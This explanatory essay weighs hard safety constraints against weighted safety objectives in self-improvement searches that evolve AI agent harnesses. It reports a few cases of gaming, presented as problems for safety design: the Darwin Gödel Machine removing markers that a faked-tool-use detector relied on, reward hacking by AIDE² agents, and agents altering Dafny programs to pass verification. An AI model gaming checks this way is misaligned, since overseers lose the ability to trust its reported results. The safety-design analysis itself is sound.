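# Safety as a hard constraint or a weighted objective in self-improvement search

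## How a self-improvement search selects, and where a safety score enters

A self-improvement search builds AI agents by trial and selection. A language model edits an agent, an evaluator scores the edited version, and the search keeps some versions for further editing. The search usually leaves the language model fixed and changes the harness, which is the prompts, tools, rules and control code around the model. The harness determines, for example, how the agent opens a file, how many attempts it makes at a problem, and whether it runs the tests before submitting its work.

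Most of these searches score only success at the task. A designer who also wants the agents to be safe or honest can measure that with a second set of tests, but must then decide how to use that score. A weighted objective multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results, so a gain in one can offset a loss in the other. A hard constraint, or filter, sets a threshold on the safety score and excludes every version below it, however good that version is at the task. A designer can also keep the two scores separate and retain several agents with different trade-offs between them. How much these choices differ in practice depends on how the search selects and where in the loop it uses the safety score.

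### The loop in the Darwin Gödel Machine

The idea of a program that improves itself is older than language models. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces it through Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the rewrite raises its expected utility. Nobody can produce such proofs for a practical agent, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test. Its system, DGM, starts from a single coding agent with two tools, one for shell commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. It makes 80 new agents, one per iteration.

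Each iteration begins with the choice of a parent, the version that the next edit will start from. Parents come from the archive, the store of past versions. The DGM draws them at random, with odds proportional to

weight = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + children)

where the score is the share of benchmark tasks the agent solves and "children" counts its earlier offspring that can still edit code. The first factor favours good agents and the second favours neglected ones. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks is about ten times as likely to become a parent as one that solves 20%, if neither has children yet. Once the better agent has nine working children, the two are roughly level. Only an agent with a perfect score drops out of the draw, so weak versions always keep some chance.

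The next step is to edit the parent. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log and test results from a task the parent failed, then describes one general improvement in the form of a software issue. The parent makes that change to its own code, and the edited version is a candidate. The editor is whichever model writes the edits, which in the DGM is the agent itself.

Evaluation is expensive (60 tasks of the main benchmark cost about $350), so the DGM does it in stages. A candidate first gets 10 tasks, mostly to check that it can still edit a codebase. If it can, it gets 50 more. On the main benchmark, a candidate that solves over 40% of those 60 and ranks among the archive's top two gets another 140. Even with staged evaluation, a full run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

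In the last step, the acceptance gate, the loop accepts or rejects the candidate. The DGM's gate is lenient. A candidate enters the archive if it compiles and can still edit code, whatever its score. Even so, the gate removes many candidates, since only 51.3% of the agents generated in the main experiment had basic editing ability.

The best agent solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from open-source Python projects, up from 20.0% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the figure rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Much of the improvement depended on the selection rule. When Zhang and colleagues always chose the highest scorer as the parent, the SWE-bench result fell to 39.7%, and when they dropped the archive and always edited the latest working version, it fell to 23.0%.

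The DGM already treats benchmark score as a matter of degree and the ability to compile and edit code as pass or fail. An agent's score affects its odds of becoming a parent, but no score can make up for lacking that ability. This makes sense for the DGM because an agent that cannot edit code can have no descendants, while an agent with a poor score may still lead to a better one. The line that produced the best agent twice passed through a version worse than its parent. Much of the disagreement over how to count safety is about whether it is more like benchmark score or the ability to edit code.

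Neither property measures safety. For safety, the DGM experiments relied on sandboxes, time limits and people monitoring the changes, all outside the selection rule. The 2025 paper warns that the loop could amplify misalignment from one generation to the next if the benchmarks leave safety out. It also suggests that the loop could improve safety, provided the evaluation criteria include it.

### What followed

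The DGM's scores are now out of date. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) started with an agent that, thanks to a newer open model, already solved 68.3% of a 60-task SWE-bench subset, and they raised this to 78.3%. On Polyglot, they raised the score from 50.8% to 93.3%. The loop has changed less than the scores, and most successors replace one part of it.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine replaced the parent rule with one that judges a version by the pooled results of that version and all its descendants, on the theory that a mediocre agent with excellent descendants is worth editing again. Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, cite its result as 56.7% on a 60-task subset. The Mendel system kept that parent rule and changed the evidence the editor sees. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the agent rewrite the code that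 writes its edits, but kept parent selection and evaluation fixed in the main experiments. Their gains on Polyglot were comparable to the DGM's.

AIDE², a system from Weco AI, has a much stricter gate. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept a rewrite only if it beat the best agent so far on held-out data. Seven of the 99 proposed rewrites passed, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778.

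None of these searches selected on a safety score. A score can, however, act almost as a filter. In the *Hyperagents* runs that optimised two kinds of task together, an agent that failed the first stage of evaluation on either kind scored zero on all remaining tasks of both kinds, so success on one kind could not make up for failure on the other.

### Four places for a safety score

A safety score can affect which versions are chosen as parents, which are admitted to the archive, which one runs, and what feedback the editor receives. A designer can use a different rule for each decision.

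When a safety score is used to choose parents, it changes how often the search builds on each version but doesn't delete any. *Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) evolved coding agents for two objectives, functionality (the code passes its unit tests) and security (the code withstands known exploits). The search uses several weightings of the two, keeps the best harness found so far for each weighting, and normally breeds that weighting's next candidate from it. A harness bred mainly for security therefore need not compete with one bred mainly for functionality.

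Admission is more drastic, because a rejected candidate normally leaves no descendants. In *HarnessEvolve* (2026), a judge model scores each edited file for leaked test answers, and the search rejects any update over the threshold before comparing performance. *SafeEvolve* (2026) runs parent and candidate on the same tasks and rejects a candidate that does worse than its parent on safety, ordinary usefulness or quality of execution. In *SHE* (2026), a candidate has to improve a joint criterion of safety and utility. The search accepted updates in rounds 0, 3, 4 and 5 and then none until round 17, although some candidates in between were better on a single metric. It kept the rejected candidates as negative evidence, so even a strict gate can preserve information from them.

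The rule for choosing which agent to deploy can differ from the rule that guided the search. Yu and colleagues deploy the candidate whose worse score is highest, chosen from all candidates ever evaluated, including those the search later replaced. A designer could similarly let unsafe versions serve as ancestors and apply the safety threshold only to the deployed version. But in a DGM-style system every parent also runs, because it has to edit its own code, so a check at deployment protects users but not the sandbox.

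Feedback affects what the editor proposes, before any selection happens. *SafeEvolve* also uses feedback. It summarises safety failures, such as an agent obeying an instruction planted in its data, and turns them into edits of the safety prompt or of a library of safety procedures. Evidence from coding suggests that feedback can have a large effect. With the same model, starting agent and number of evaluations and edits, Liu and colleagues reached 93.2% on a Polyglot subset where the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 77.9%, and the main difference was the evidence given to the editor. It is only a guess that safety would respond as strongly. The editor also learns something about the test from feedback, which matters if the test is easy to game.

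### The score and the safety behind it

A safety score is an agent's result on particular tests, run by a particular evaluator on a particular day, but it stands for how the agent behaves in every situation it will meet. In *Harmony Harness*, for example, security means that the agent's code resists a set of exploits. An agent whose code resists them could still delete a user's files or misreport its own work.

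*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) builds the distinction into its formal model of the loop. One term estimates how useful an update is, and another represents the safety and authorisation evidence that the system requires before committing to it. An update that passes the safety condition complies with the controls represented at that step, but those controls may omit things that users need. A filter is therefore a hard constraint only on what it tests. *Masked Erosion* (2026) studies how an acceptance gate affects safeguards that the score barely measures, and finds that they can change considerably while the score stays the same.

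The search itself can also open the gap by gaming the check, which means raising the measured score without raising the safety it is meant to measure. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a case in which the DGM removed the markers that a detector of faked tool use relied on. Safety can also improve when the search doesn't select for it. On a task family outside the selection benchmark, the AIDE² agents' rate of reward hacking (improving the number they could see without a matching gain in the real objective) fell from 55% to 32% over the run, although no selection score included it. Srikanth and colleagues measured this on 38 cases and could not say which rewrites were responsible, so it is weak evidence that safety will improve without being selected for. It does show that behaviour can change a lot without direct selection.

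### Four candidates and a filter

Suppose a search has produced four candidates, with both scores out of 100. The numbers are invented.

| Candidate | Task score | Safety score | Passes a threshold of 80? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 40 | 98 | yes |
| B | 55 | 85 | yes |
| C | 80 | 70 | no |
| D | 90 | 20 | no |

All four lie on the Pareto frontier, the set of candidates that cannot be improved on one objective without losing on the other. Going down the table, each candidate scores higher on the task and lower on safety than the one above it. Fitness, the number a search uses to rank candidates, is just the task score here, so without a safety rule, D ranks first.

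A filter with a threshold of 80 removes C and D and selects B, the better performer of the remaining two. The alignment tax, the task performance given up to meet the safety requirement, is 35 points, the difference between D's 90 and B's 55. C misses the threshold by 10 points and D by 60, but the filter rejects both. A's extra 13 points of safety over B do not affect the choice. The choice also depends heavily on the threshold. With a threshold above 70 and up to 85, the filter selects B, but at exactly 70 it selects C, and just above 85 it selects A. The other selection rules do not all select B from these four candidates.

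The effect of a safety filter also depends on where it is applied. This example uses the DGM's formula for choosing parents and assumes that none of the four candidates has children yet. If the filter controls admission to the archive, only A and B are admitted, and B gets about 70% of the next edits. If the filter controls only which version runs, all four stay in the archive, and C and D together get about 68% of the edits. With the same rule and threshold, B is deployed now in both cases, but in the second case most of the next generation descends from candidates that failed the safety test.

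## The case for a weighted objective

The simplest way to count safety in a self-improvement search is to add it to the fitness. With a weight w between 0 and 1, the fitness becomes

F = (1 − w) × task + w × safety

At w = 0, the search ranks candidates by task score alone, and at w = 1, by safety score alone. In between, one more point of safety makes up for a loss of w / (1 − w) points on the task, which is one point at w = 0.5 and three at w = 0.75.

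The rate only makes sense if the two scores use comparable scales. Google's AlphaEvolve improves programs by the same kind of search, and Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches* suggests that its users divide each metric by its starting value before weighting it. Otherwise, the guide warns, a metric with no upper limit will dominate one that runs from 0 to 1. The guide's constraints mostly concern correctness and feasibility, but the designer faces the same choice between a hard constraint and a weighted objective.

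### What a weight offers the search

A weighted objective rewards every gain in safety, while a filter gives no credit for a gain that doesn't cross the threshold. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* makes this argument about scoring programs in AlphaEvolve. A program that passes four out of five tests should score 0.8, because rejecting it discards the information that it is nearly right. The document recommends treating even a hard constraint as a penalty that shrinks as the program gets closer to meeting it.

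The choice between a hard constraint and a weighted objective matters most when a search starts with no safe candidate. A hard constraint then rejects every candidate, leaving the search nothing to rank. In *Theoretical and numerical constraint-handling techniques used with evolutionary algorithms*, Coello Coello (2002) says this is the main reason most researchers in evolutionary computation choose penalties that tolerate an infeasible start (one that breaks the constraints). He describes a method that penalised candidates only by how many constraints they broke. On one problem, the first generation contained no feasible candidate and the algorithm could barely distinguish between candidates, so its designer had to run a second evolutionary algorithm to find a starting population. *A Review on Constraint Handling Techniques for Population-based Algorithms* (2022) also criticises rejecting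 infeasible candidates outright, because it uses many evaluations and often fails.

Evaluations take much more computation in a self-improvement search than in the numerical problems that these surveys cover. A Darwin Gödel Machine run makes only 80 agents, so it can't spare many rounds in which every candidate gets the same verdict. A designer who uses a filter also needs a rule for when nothing passes, and the rules in use differ a lot. *DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) chooses among a language model's possible responses under a limit on risk, but considers all of them if none meets the limit. *LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) evolves an agent's outputs and actions, and halts if every option violates the safety constraints.

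Supporters also say that using a weight makes the trade-off explicit. *AgentCanary* (2026), a security test for AI agents, publishes its weights and the reasons for them, so anyone who disagrees can recompute the score with different weights. For example, when the user's own request is harmful, the score gives a weight of 0.7 to preventing the harmful outcome and none to task utility, since there is no legitimate task.

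This openness depends on the designer. Wan and colleagues write their objective as reward minus side effects, with no coefficient, which in effect gives both terms a weight of one even though they have no common unit. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, add that a designer can relax a requirement by lowering its weight, and the change will look like routine tuning. Lowering a threshold, by contrast, visibly changes the requirement. A reader can learn from a published weight the rate at which the search trades safety for performance, but not how safe the resulting agent will be.

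### A constraint as an unstated price

The strongest argument for weights is that a constraint also sets a weight, but leaves it unstated. In the four-candidate example, a filter at 80 rejects C and selects B. That choice gives up 25 points of task score for 15 points of safety, or about 1.67 task points per safety point, even if the designer never calculated that rate. Since the designer is making a trade-off anyway, it seems better to choose the rate deliberately.

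The mathematics behind this is the Lagrangian. The constrained problem is to maximise task(x) over candidates x, subject to safety(x) ≥ 80. The Lagrangian moves the constraint into the objective:

L(x, λ) = task(x) + λ × (safety(x) − 80), with λ ≥ 0

The multiplier λ is the value of one safety point in task points, so L adds λ for each safety point above the threshold and subtracts λ for each point below it. For a fixed λ, the term −80λ is the same for every candidate, so ranking by L gives the same order as ranking by task + λ × safety, or by F with w = λ / (1 + λ).

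A filter and a weighted objective can select exactly the same agent. Suppose a harness's safety score s can be set anywhere from 0 to 100, and its task score is 100 − s²/100. A filter at 80 leads to s = 80 and a task score of 36. Near that point, raising safety by one point lowers the task score by about 1.6 points, so λ = 1.6 and the weight is w = 1.6 / 2.6, or about 0.615. Maximising F with that weight also gives s = 80.

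Two conditions together guarantee that some weight on safety makes the constrained optimum also maximise the weighted sum. The first is convexity. The designs must form a continuous range without gaps, and a blend of two designs must do at least as well on each score as the corresponding average of their scores. The dial example meets this condition because each further point of safety lowers the other score by more than the last. The second is a strictly feasible point (Slater's condition), meaning a design that scores above the safety threshold. Without one, there may be no finite weight that is high enough. If several designs tie at the right weight, the weighted sum alone does not determine which of them the search will return.

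### Adjusting the price during training

A designer can know that a right penalty weight exists without knowing its value. In an example from Ramirez and colleagues, a neural network had to set at least half its parameters to zero, and finding a weight that achieved this without overshooting took seven training runs. The alternative is to fix the threshold and have the training process find the weight.

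Researchers in constrained reinforcement learning worked on this for years before anyone applied it to language models. Reinforcement learning trains an agent on rewards for its actions, and the constrained version adds limits on other quantities, such as energy use. The usual method alternates between improving the agent at the current price and updating the price:

new λ = max(0, λ + step × (threshold − safety))

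The weight rises while the agent is below the threshold and falls when it is above. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) gave this method a theoretical basis in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*. They proved that, given bounded rewards and a strictly feasible point, the best weight yields exactly the value of the constrained optimum, even though the problem isn't convex in the usual sense. The proof relies on the fact that, for any two policies (rules for choosing actions), each weighted average of their results can be achieved by some other policy, so there are no gaps between them.

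This result is about the value of the optimum, and finding the policy that achieves it is harder. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that the optimal weight on the constraint may reveal little about the optimal policy. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) gives a small example where the best policy has to randomise, with a probability of 2/3, but training with a fixed weight often produces a deterministic policy. If the weight is adjusted during training, training may never settle. In *ReLOAD* (2023), Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues trained a simulated walker under a limit on its height, and within a single run it alternated between walking normally and lying on the ground. The average over training converged, but the final agent could do either. They modified the updates to damp these oscillations.

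Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, trained language models with a weight on harmfulness that is adjusted during training. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model towards responses that people prefer. They had people judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and trained a reward model on the first set of judgments and a cost model on the second. They wanted every response to stay within a cost limit, but that is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. They also tried seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved one objective at the expense of the other, and even the moderate ones, 1 and 2, did worse than the adjusted weight. Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses on their evaluation set fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The adjusted weight explains only part of this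 drop, because each round also used fresh human judgments and the later rounds added new attack prompts.

Newer methods now start from Safe RLHF and modify it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee about how likely the trained model is to meet the limit, and adds one. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) goes back to a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and applies the trade-off while the model generates text. It also describes RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average.

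Evidence from outside language models also favours adjusting the penalty during training. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed penalties, spread over six orders of magnitude, and none hit the 70% target. When they adjusted the penalty during training, 15 of the 20 step sizes they tried hit it. The adjusted version reached 84% accuracy, compared with 74% for the fixed penalty that came closest to the target. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a fixed penalty that worked.

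All these methods make small changes to a model's numerical parameters, whereas a self-improvement search chooses from a limited number of finished programs.

### Why no weight selects B

The table gives the fitness of the four invented candidates at several weights.

| Candidate (task, safety) | w = 0.1 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.6 | w = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (40, 98) | 45.8 | 69.0 | **74.8** | **86.4** |
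| B (55, 85) | 58.0 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 79.0 |
| C (80, 70) | 79.0 | **75.0** | 74.0 | 72.0 |
| D (90, 20) | **83.0** | 55.0 | 48.0 | 34.0 |

D scores 90 − 70w, C scores 80 − 10w, A scores 40 + 58w, and B scores 55 + 30w. D scores highest when w is below about 0.167, C when w is between about 0.167 and 0.588, and A when w is above about 0.588. B never scores highest, because it beats A only when w is below about 0.536 and beats C only when w is above 0.625. It comes closest at w ≈ 0.588, where it is about 1.5 points behind.

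B is on the Pareto frontier, like the other three candidates, but no weighted sum of task score and safety would select it. If the candidates are plotted with task score on one axis and safety on the other, a weighted sum can select only points on the outer edge, where a straight line moved in from outside would first touch. B is inside that edge. At B's task score of 55, the straight line from A to C is at a safety score of 87.5, and B has only 85. With a safety score of 88, B would win at some weights.

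Dents like this are common among finished programs, because the search need not produce a candidate on or above the line between two others. They can also occur when the designs form a continuous range. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimising cos(x) for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin(x) below some limit between 0 and 1. With a penalty coefficient below 1, the minimum is at π/2, which breaks the limit. With a coefficient above 1, it is at 0, which meets the limit but makes cos(x) as large as possible. No coefficient gives the correct answer, which lies between these two points.

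Adjusting λ during the search doesn't find B either. With a safety threshold of 80 and λ starting at 0, the search first selects D, then C once λ passes 0.2, then A once it passes about 1.43. A is above the threshold, so λ falls and the search returns to C. If the steps are small, the search ends up alternating between A and C, selecting C about 64% of the time. Its average safety score is 80 and its average task score is about 65.7, almost 11 points higher than B's. This difference is the "duality gap" that Paternain and colleagues ruled out for policies that can mix.

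A designer could build the mixture. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019) does this with policies, by drawing one at random and then running it. A harness that drew A or C at random for each job would meet the threshold on average and outperform B, but it would also give nearly two jobs in three to an agent that fails the safety test. That is acceptable if the threshold is meant to limit total harm across many jobs, but not if it is the minimum level of safety that every user should get.

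A reasonable defence of the weighted sum is that B is a poor trade-off. Moving from C to B gives up 1.67 task points per point of safety gained, while moving from B to A gives up only 1.15. Anyone who accepts the first trade should also accept the second and end up at A. A designer who values every point of safety equally therefore has no reason to choose B, and one who prefers B must value the points below 80 more than the points above it.

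Researchers disagree about whether safety has a clear threshold. Ramirez and colleagues, who argue for constraints, accept that a penalty is often better for a preference, or for a proxy measure with no clear threshold, because a hard limit would be stricter than the problem warrants. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) argues that safety, legality and privacy should be non-negotiable, and objects that a weighted sum lets extra helpfulness offset violations of them. A benchmark score looks more like a proxy than a line between safe and unsafe, which favours a weighted objective. But some of the behaviour the score measures, such as deleting a user's files, is hard to assign a weight to.

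A designer can select points like B without a filter by using Tchebycheff scoring, which ranks each candidate by its largest weighted shortfall from a target.

### When the higher score wins anyway

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, part of its advice for AlphaEvolve, warns that when the objective is score minus w times penalty, the search may get a higher total by ignoring the constraint. D is an example at w = 0.1, where it comes first by four points despite a safety score of 20. The search is working correctly, because D has the highest value of the formula.

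Google Cloud advises increasing the penalty weight substantially and, if the problem persists, adding an instruction to the problem description that solutions violating the constraint are invalid whatever they score. That instruction is a hard constraint written in words. It affects what the editor proposes but not how the evaluator ranks the results, so a program that violates the constraint can still rank first. Google Cloud also warns of the opposite problem, in which the search raises one easy part of the score without improving the rest. It suggests lowering that part's weight, which may take two or three trial runs to get right.

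The advice as a whole only partly supports weights. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* recommends a weighted sum as the simplest way to start with several goals, but tells users to enforce correctness and feasibility separately, as a hard gate. *Evaluator implementation patterns* would turn the same kind of constraint into a graded penalty. Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* uses both approaches. Code that contains a security violation or doesn't compile gets a flat penalty, such as −1,000,000,000,000, and never runs. Code that passes this stage loses points according to how many functional tests it fails. A flat penalty that large works as a filter, so the security checks are in effect a hard constraint.

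### Making the penalty very large

Increasing the penalty only partly fixes these failures in the weighted sum. Raising w eliminates D and then C, but above 0.588 the winner is always A. The formula keeps rewarding safety beyond the required level. At the extreme, it favours an agent that does almost nothing, since such an agent rarely does harm. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) avoids this by reversing the roles of safety and usefulness. It evolves harnesses to minimise security risk subject to a requirement on usefulness, so that a harness can't look safe by disabling useful behaviour.

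The reply does work for a different formula, which penalises only the shortfall below the threshold:

F = task − r × max(0, 80 − safety)

D now wins when r is below 0.2, C wins when r is between 0.2 and 2.5, and B wins when r is above 2.5. Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exempt penalties on the violation itself from their criticism. But this formula needs a safety threshold and doesn't reward safety above it. When r is large, it ranks every passing candidate above every failing one, unless the failing one is both very close to the threshold and very good at the task. The formula then acts as a filter that also ranks the candidates it rejects, which is still an advantage over a plain filter because, when no candidate is safe, the ranking shows which is closest to passing.

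It is hard to know how large r should be. Coello Coello describes the "minimum penalty rule", which keeps the penalty just above the level at which an infeasible candidate would win. For these four candidates, that level is 2.5. If the search found a fifth candidate with a task score of 95 and a safety score of 78, the level would rise to 20, because that candidate misses the threshold by only two points. A designer who wants to rule out every such near miss in advance will choose a very large r.

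Runarsson and Yao (2000) explain in *Stochastic Ranking for Constrained Evolutionary Optimization* that once the penalty is large enough, task performance stops mattering in any comparison that involves an infeasible candidate. The search will probably find a feasible design, but it may be a poor one. If the feasible designs form separate clusters, the search tends to get stuck in the first one it reaches, because the route to a better cluster passes through infeasible designs that it no longer explores. C, for instance, scores 54 at r = 2.6, just behind B, and would still be a likely parent in a search that favours high fitness, but at r = 100 it scores −920.

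Runarsson and Yao's method lets infeasible candidates compete. When it compares two neighbours in the ranking and at least one is infeasible, it ignores the constraints with a probability of 0.45. On 13 benchmark functions, its results were significantly better than the latest published ones on all but one. A computer can evaluate these mathematical functions hundreds of thousands of times, so the benefit may not be as large in a search limited to far fewer evaluations. The Darwin Gödel Machine's path through weaker versions doesn't show whether allowing less safe versions helps a search, because those versions were weaker at the task and nobody measured whether they were less safe.

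## The case for a hard constraint

A designer who makes the penalty for a shortfall large enough has almost built a filter. It is simpler to state the filter directly:

maximise task(x) over all candidates x with safety(x) ≥ threshold

The safety score decides which candidates are eligible, and the task score decides which of those wins.

The main argument for a hard constraint is that no gain on the task can make up for a violation. With a threshold of 80, the filter rejects candidate D at a task score of 90 and would still reject it at 9,000. Under a weighted objective, a large enough task gain can offset any violation, and a search is good at finding such gains. Suppose w = 0.5 and each edit adds 6 points to the task score and takes 5 from safety. Each edit raises the fitness by half a point, so the search keeps all of them. After ten edits, the agent's task score has risen from 40 to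 100 and its safety score has fallen from 90 to 40. A filter at 80 allows the first two edits and blocks the third. A weight of 0.6 would also have blocked this sequence, but not one in which each edit adds 8 points to the task score and takes 5 from safety. The designer has to choose the weight before knowing which trade-offs the editor will find.

A high task score is evidence that an update is useful, but Chen and colleagues make the related argument that it should not be treated as permission to reuse the update more widely.

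The argument is easiest to accept when the harm is irreversible. Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2022), in *Are Evolutionary Algorithms Safe Optimizers?*, study searches in which a bad candidate can break equipment or injure someone. They distinguish safety constraints from feasibility constraints, the ordinary limits on what counts as a usable design. A search can violate a feasibility constraint any number of times without serious consequences, but for a safety constraint the designer sets a budget of unsafe evaluations, which may be zero, and the search stops once it exceeds that budget. One of their examples is a search for electrical stimulation settings for rats with spinal cord injuries, where a bad setting could harm an animal's recovery.

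In a self-improvement search, an agent that deletes files in a disposable sandbox does no lasting damage, but the same agent with access to a real account might. A filter that relies on test results can't prevent that damage, because the candidate has already run by the time the results are available.

### From proof to testing

The Gödel machine already had a hard gate. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) gave the program axioms that describe its hardware, its own initial code, its environment and its utility function, which is typically its expected future reward. One part of the program works on the task while another searches for proofs. The machine rewrites itself only after proving a statement of this form:

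utility of switching to the new code now > utility of keeping the current code

Keeping the current code includes continuing to search for better rewrites, so the proof shows that switching now is better than waiting. The proof must also account for every later rewrite that this one makes possible, which is Schmidhuber's answer to the worry that a later change could be destructive. The machine can even replace its utility function, but only if it proves that the new one is better by the old one's standards.

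Schmidhuber's Gödel machine must prove that a rewrite of its code is beneficial before making it, so safety matters only as far as the utility function includes it. If that function treats harm as a penalty, the machine will accept a harmful rewrite whose proven benefits exceed the penalty. Schmidhuber also describes a relaxed version that needs only a proof that the rewrite won't make things worse. A designer could apply that test to safety alone and use the task score to choose among the rewrites that pass.

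A gate that requires proof must reject every improvement it can't prove. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) call a gate sound if it accepts only real improvements and complete if it accepts all of them. They proved that no automated gate that always reaches a decision can be both. Their proof constructs a program that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. A proof-based gate like the Gödel machine's is sound, but it misses infinitely many real improvements.

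Missing improvements is more acceptable in a safety gate than in a gate for task performance. Rejecting a safe candidate wastes one round of the search, but if the gate accepts an unsafe one, every later version may descend from it. This favours a gate that is sound (it accepts no unsafe candidates) but incomplete (it rejects some safe ones). The incompleteness has to be limited, because a gate that rejects every candidate is also sound but allows no improvement.

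*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that later systems such as AlphaEvolve test a change by running the code instead of proving that the change is useful. A gate based on tests can still be all-or-nothing. *ETA* (2026) describes OpenETA, a system for agents that act in the physical world. Its model can propose updates based on past runs, but it can't change the tools, the controllers or the safety rules. The fixed software around the model checks each update, repeats the original task and then tries held-out tasks. The update must pass four gates, and a single safety regression gets it rejected.

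### How SEVerA combines a proof with a reward

Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEVerA*, went back to proof for part of the problem. Their system searches for agents, written as programs that call language models, and solves this problem:

maximise the average reward of agent f on the training examples, subject to: for every valid input x, the output f(x) meets the specification

The reward is a soft objective, where higher is better, while the specification is a hard constraint that applies to every valid input, including those not in any test.

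One of their tasks uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that tries to prove a program does what it should. The verifier often needs hints, such as a statement that stays true throughout a loop, and the agent's job is to add them. Agents sometimes cheat by changing the program until it is easy to verify. The hard specification therefore requires the output to be a readable Dafny program that differs from the input only in its hints. The reward depends on whether the verifier accepts the result.

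Nobody can prove much about what a large language model will output, so SEVerA wraps each model call in a contract. The planner, the language model that writes the agents, specifies what must be true of the call's input and output. When the agent runs, it draws an output from the model and checks it against the contract. If the output fails, the agent returns the violated conditions to the model and draws again, up to five times in total (rejection sampling with feedback). If all five outputs fail, the agent uses a fallback, a short conventional program that the verifier has already proved to satisfy the contract. In the Dafny task, the fallback returns the original program unchanged, which satisfies the contract but is rarely useful. In another task, a neural network has to output a number between two limits, and the fallback moves any number outside them to the nearest limit.

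The proof comes before any learning. The planner writes a program that uses the wrapped calls, and Dafny's verifier tries to prove from the contracts alone that the whole program meets the specification. If the proof fails or takes too long, the planner gets feedback on what went wrong and tries again. Once a program passes, the system can fine-tune the models inside it to increase reward. It then adds the agent to a pool, runs the best agent in the pool and gives the planner the examples on which that agent did badly. The search lasts ten iterations.

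Fine-tuning can't break the guarantee because the proof doesn't depend on the model's parameters. A wrapped call returns either an output that has just passed the check or the output of the proven fallback, whatever the parameter values are. Fine-tuning affects how often the model's outputs pass the check, and therefore how useful the agent is. A safety test only gives evidence about the version of the model that was tested.

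The guarantee depends on some unproven parts. The user supplies the checkers and a set of assumed facts about them, and a separate tool translates the verified program into Python. If any of these is wrong, the agent can break the specification despite the proof.

The table gives the percentage of held-out tasks solved, with the percentage of violations in brackets.

| Benchmark | Model alone | Best existing method | SEVerA without constraints | SEVerA |
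| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEvalDafny | 73.7 (8.1) | 86.9 (4.0) | 84.8 (5.1) | 97.0 (0) |
| DafnyBench | 68.7 (10.3) | 81.6 (8.2) | 79.2 (7.9) | 89.1 (0) |
| τ²-bench, retail | 11.3 (76.3) | 42.2 (0) | 49.4 (10.3) | 53.6 (0) |
| τ²-bench, airline | 13.2 (68.4) | 39.4 (0) | 44.7 (25.5) | 52.6 (0) |
| GSM-Symbolic | 38.3 (10.6) | 44.7 (2.1) | not reported | 66.0 (0) |

The first two rows are Dafny tasks run with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The other three use Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In τ²-bench, the agent handles customer service requests, and every tool call must follow company policy on things like refunds. In GSM-Symbolic, it turns word problems into mathematical expressions, which must be well formed.

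The zeros follow from the proof, so the task scores are more informative. SEVerA had the highest score on every benchmark in the table. In a separate task, finding a formula that fits noisy data and respects known bounds, it failed to find a provable program for 2 of 35 problems. The two existing methods always returned an answer, but one broke the bounds in about a third of cases and the other in nearly two-thirds.

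### Whether constraints lead to better programs

Banerjee and colleagues conclude that constraints also lead the search to better agents, because they remove programs that rely on shortcuts. Without constraints, the same system scored 84.8% on HumanEvalDafny, about 12 points lower than with them. Most of SEVerA's lead over the best existing method doesn't come from the fallback, which produced the final answer in only 5.1% of cases. The lead is 10.1 points overall and 8.1 points when those cases are excluded.

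The version of SEVerA without constraints differs from the full system in two ways. It accepts programs that break the specification, and it never shows the specification to the planner. A better-informed planner might write better programs even if the system rejected nothing. Feedback on failed conditions clearly matters too. When the agent redrew outputs without telling the model which conditions had failed, the score on HumanEvalDafny dropped from 97.0% to 88.8%, about two-thirds of the gap between the full system and the unconstrained one. On GSM-Symbolic, 12.8 points of the 21.3-point lead over the best existing method came from fine-tuning. Some test sets are also small. The airline test has about 40 conversations, so SEVerA's results with and without constraints differ by about three conversations.

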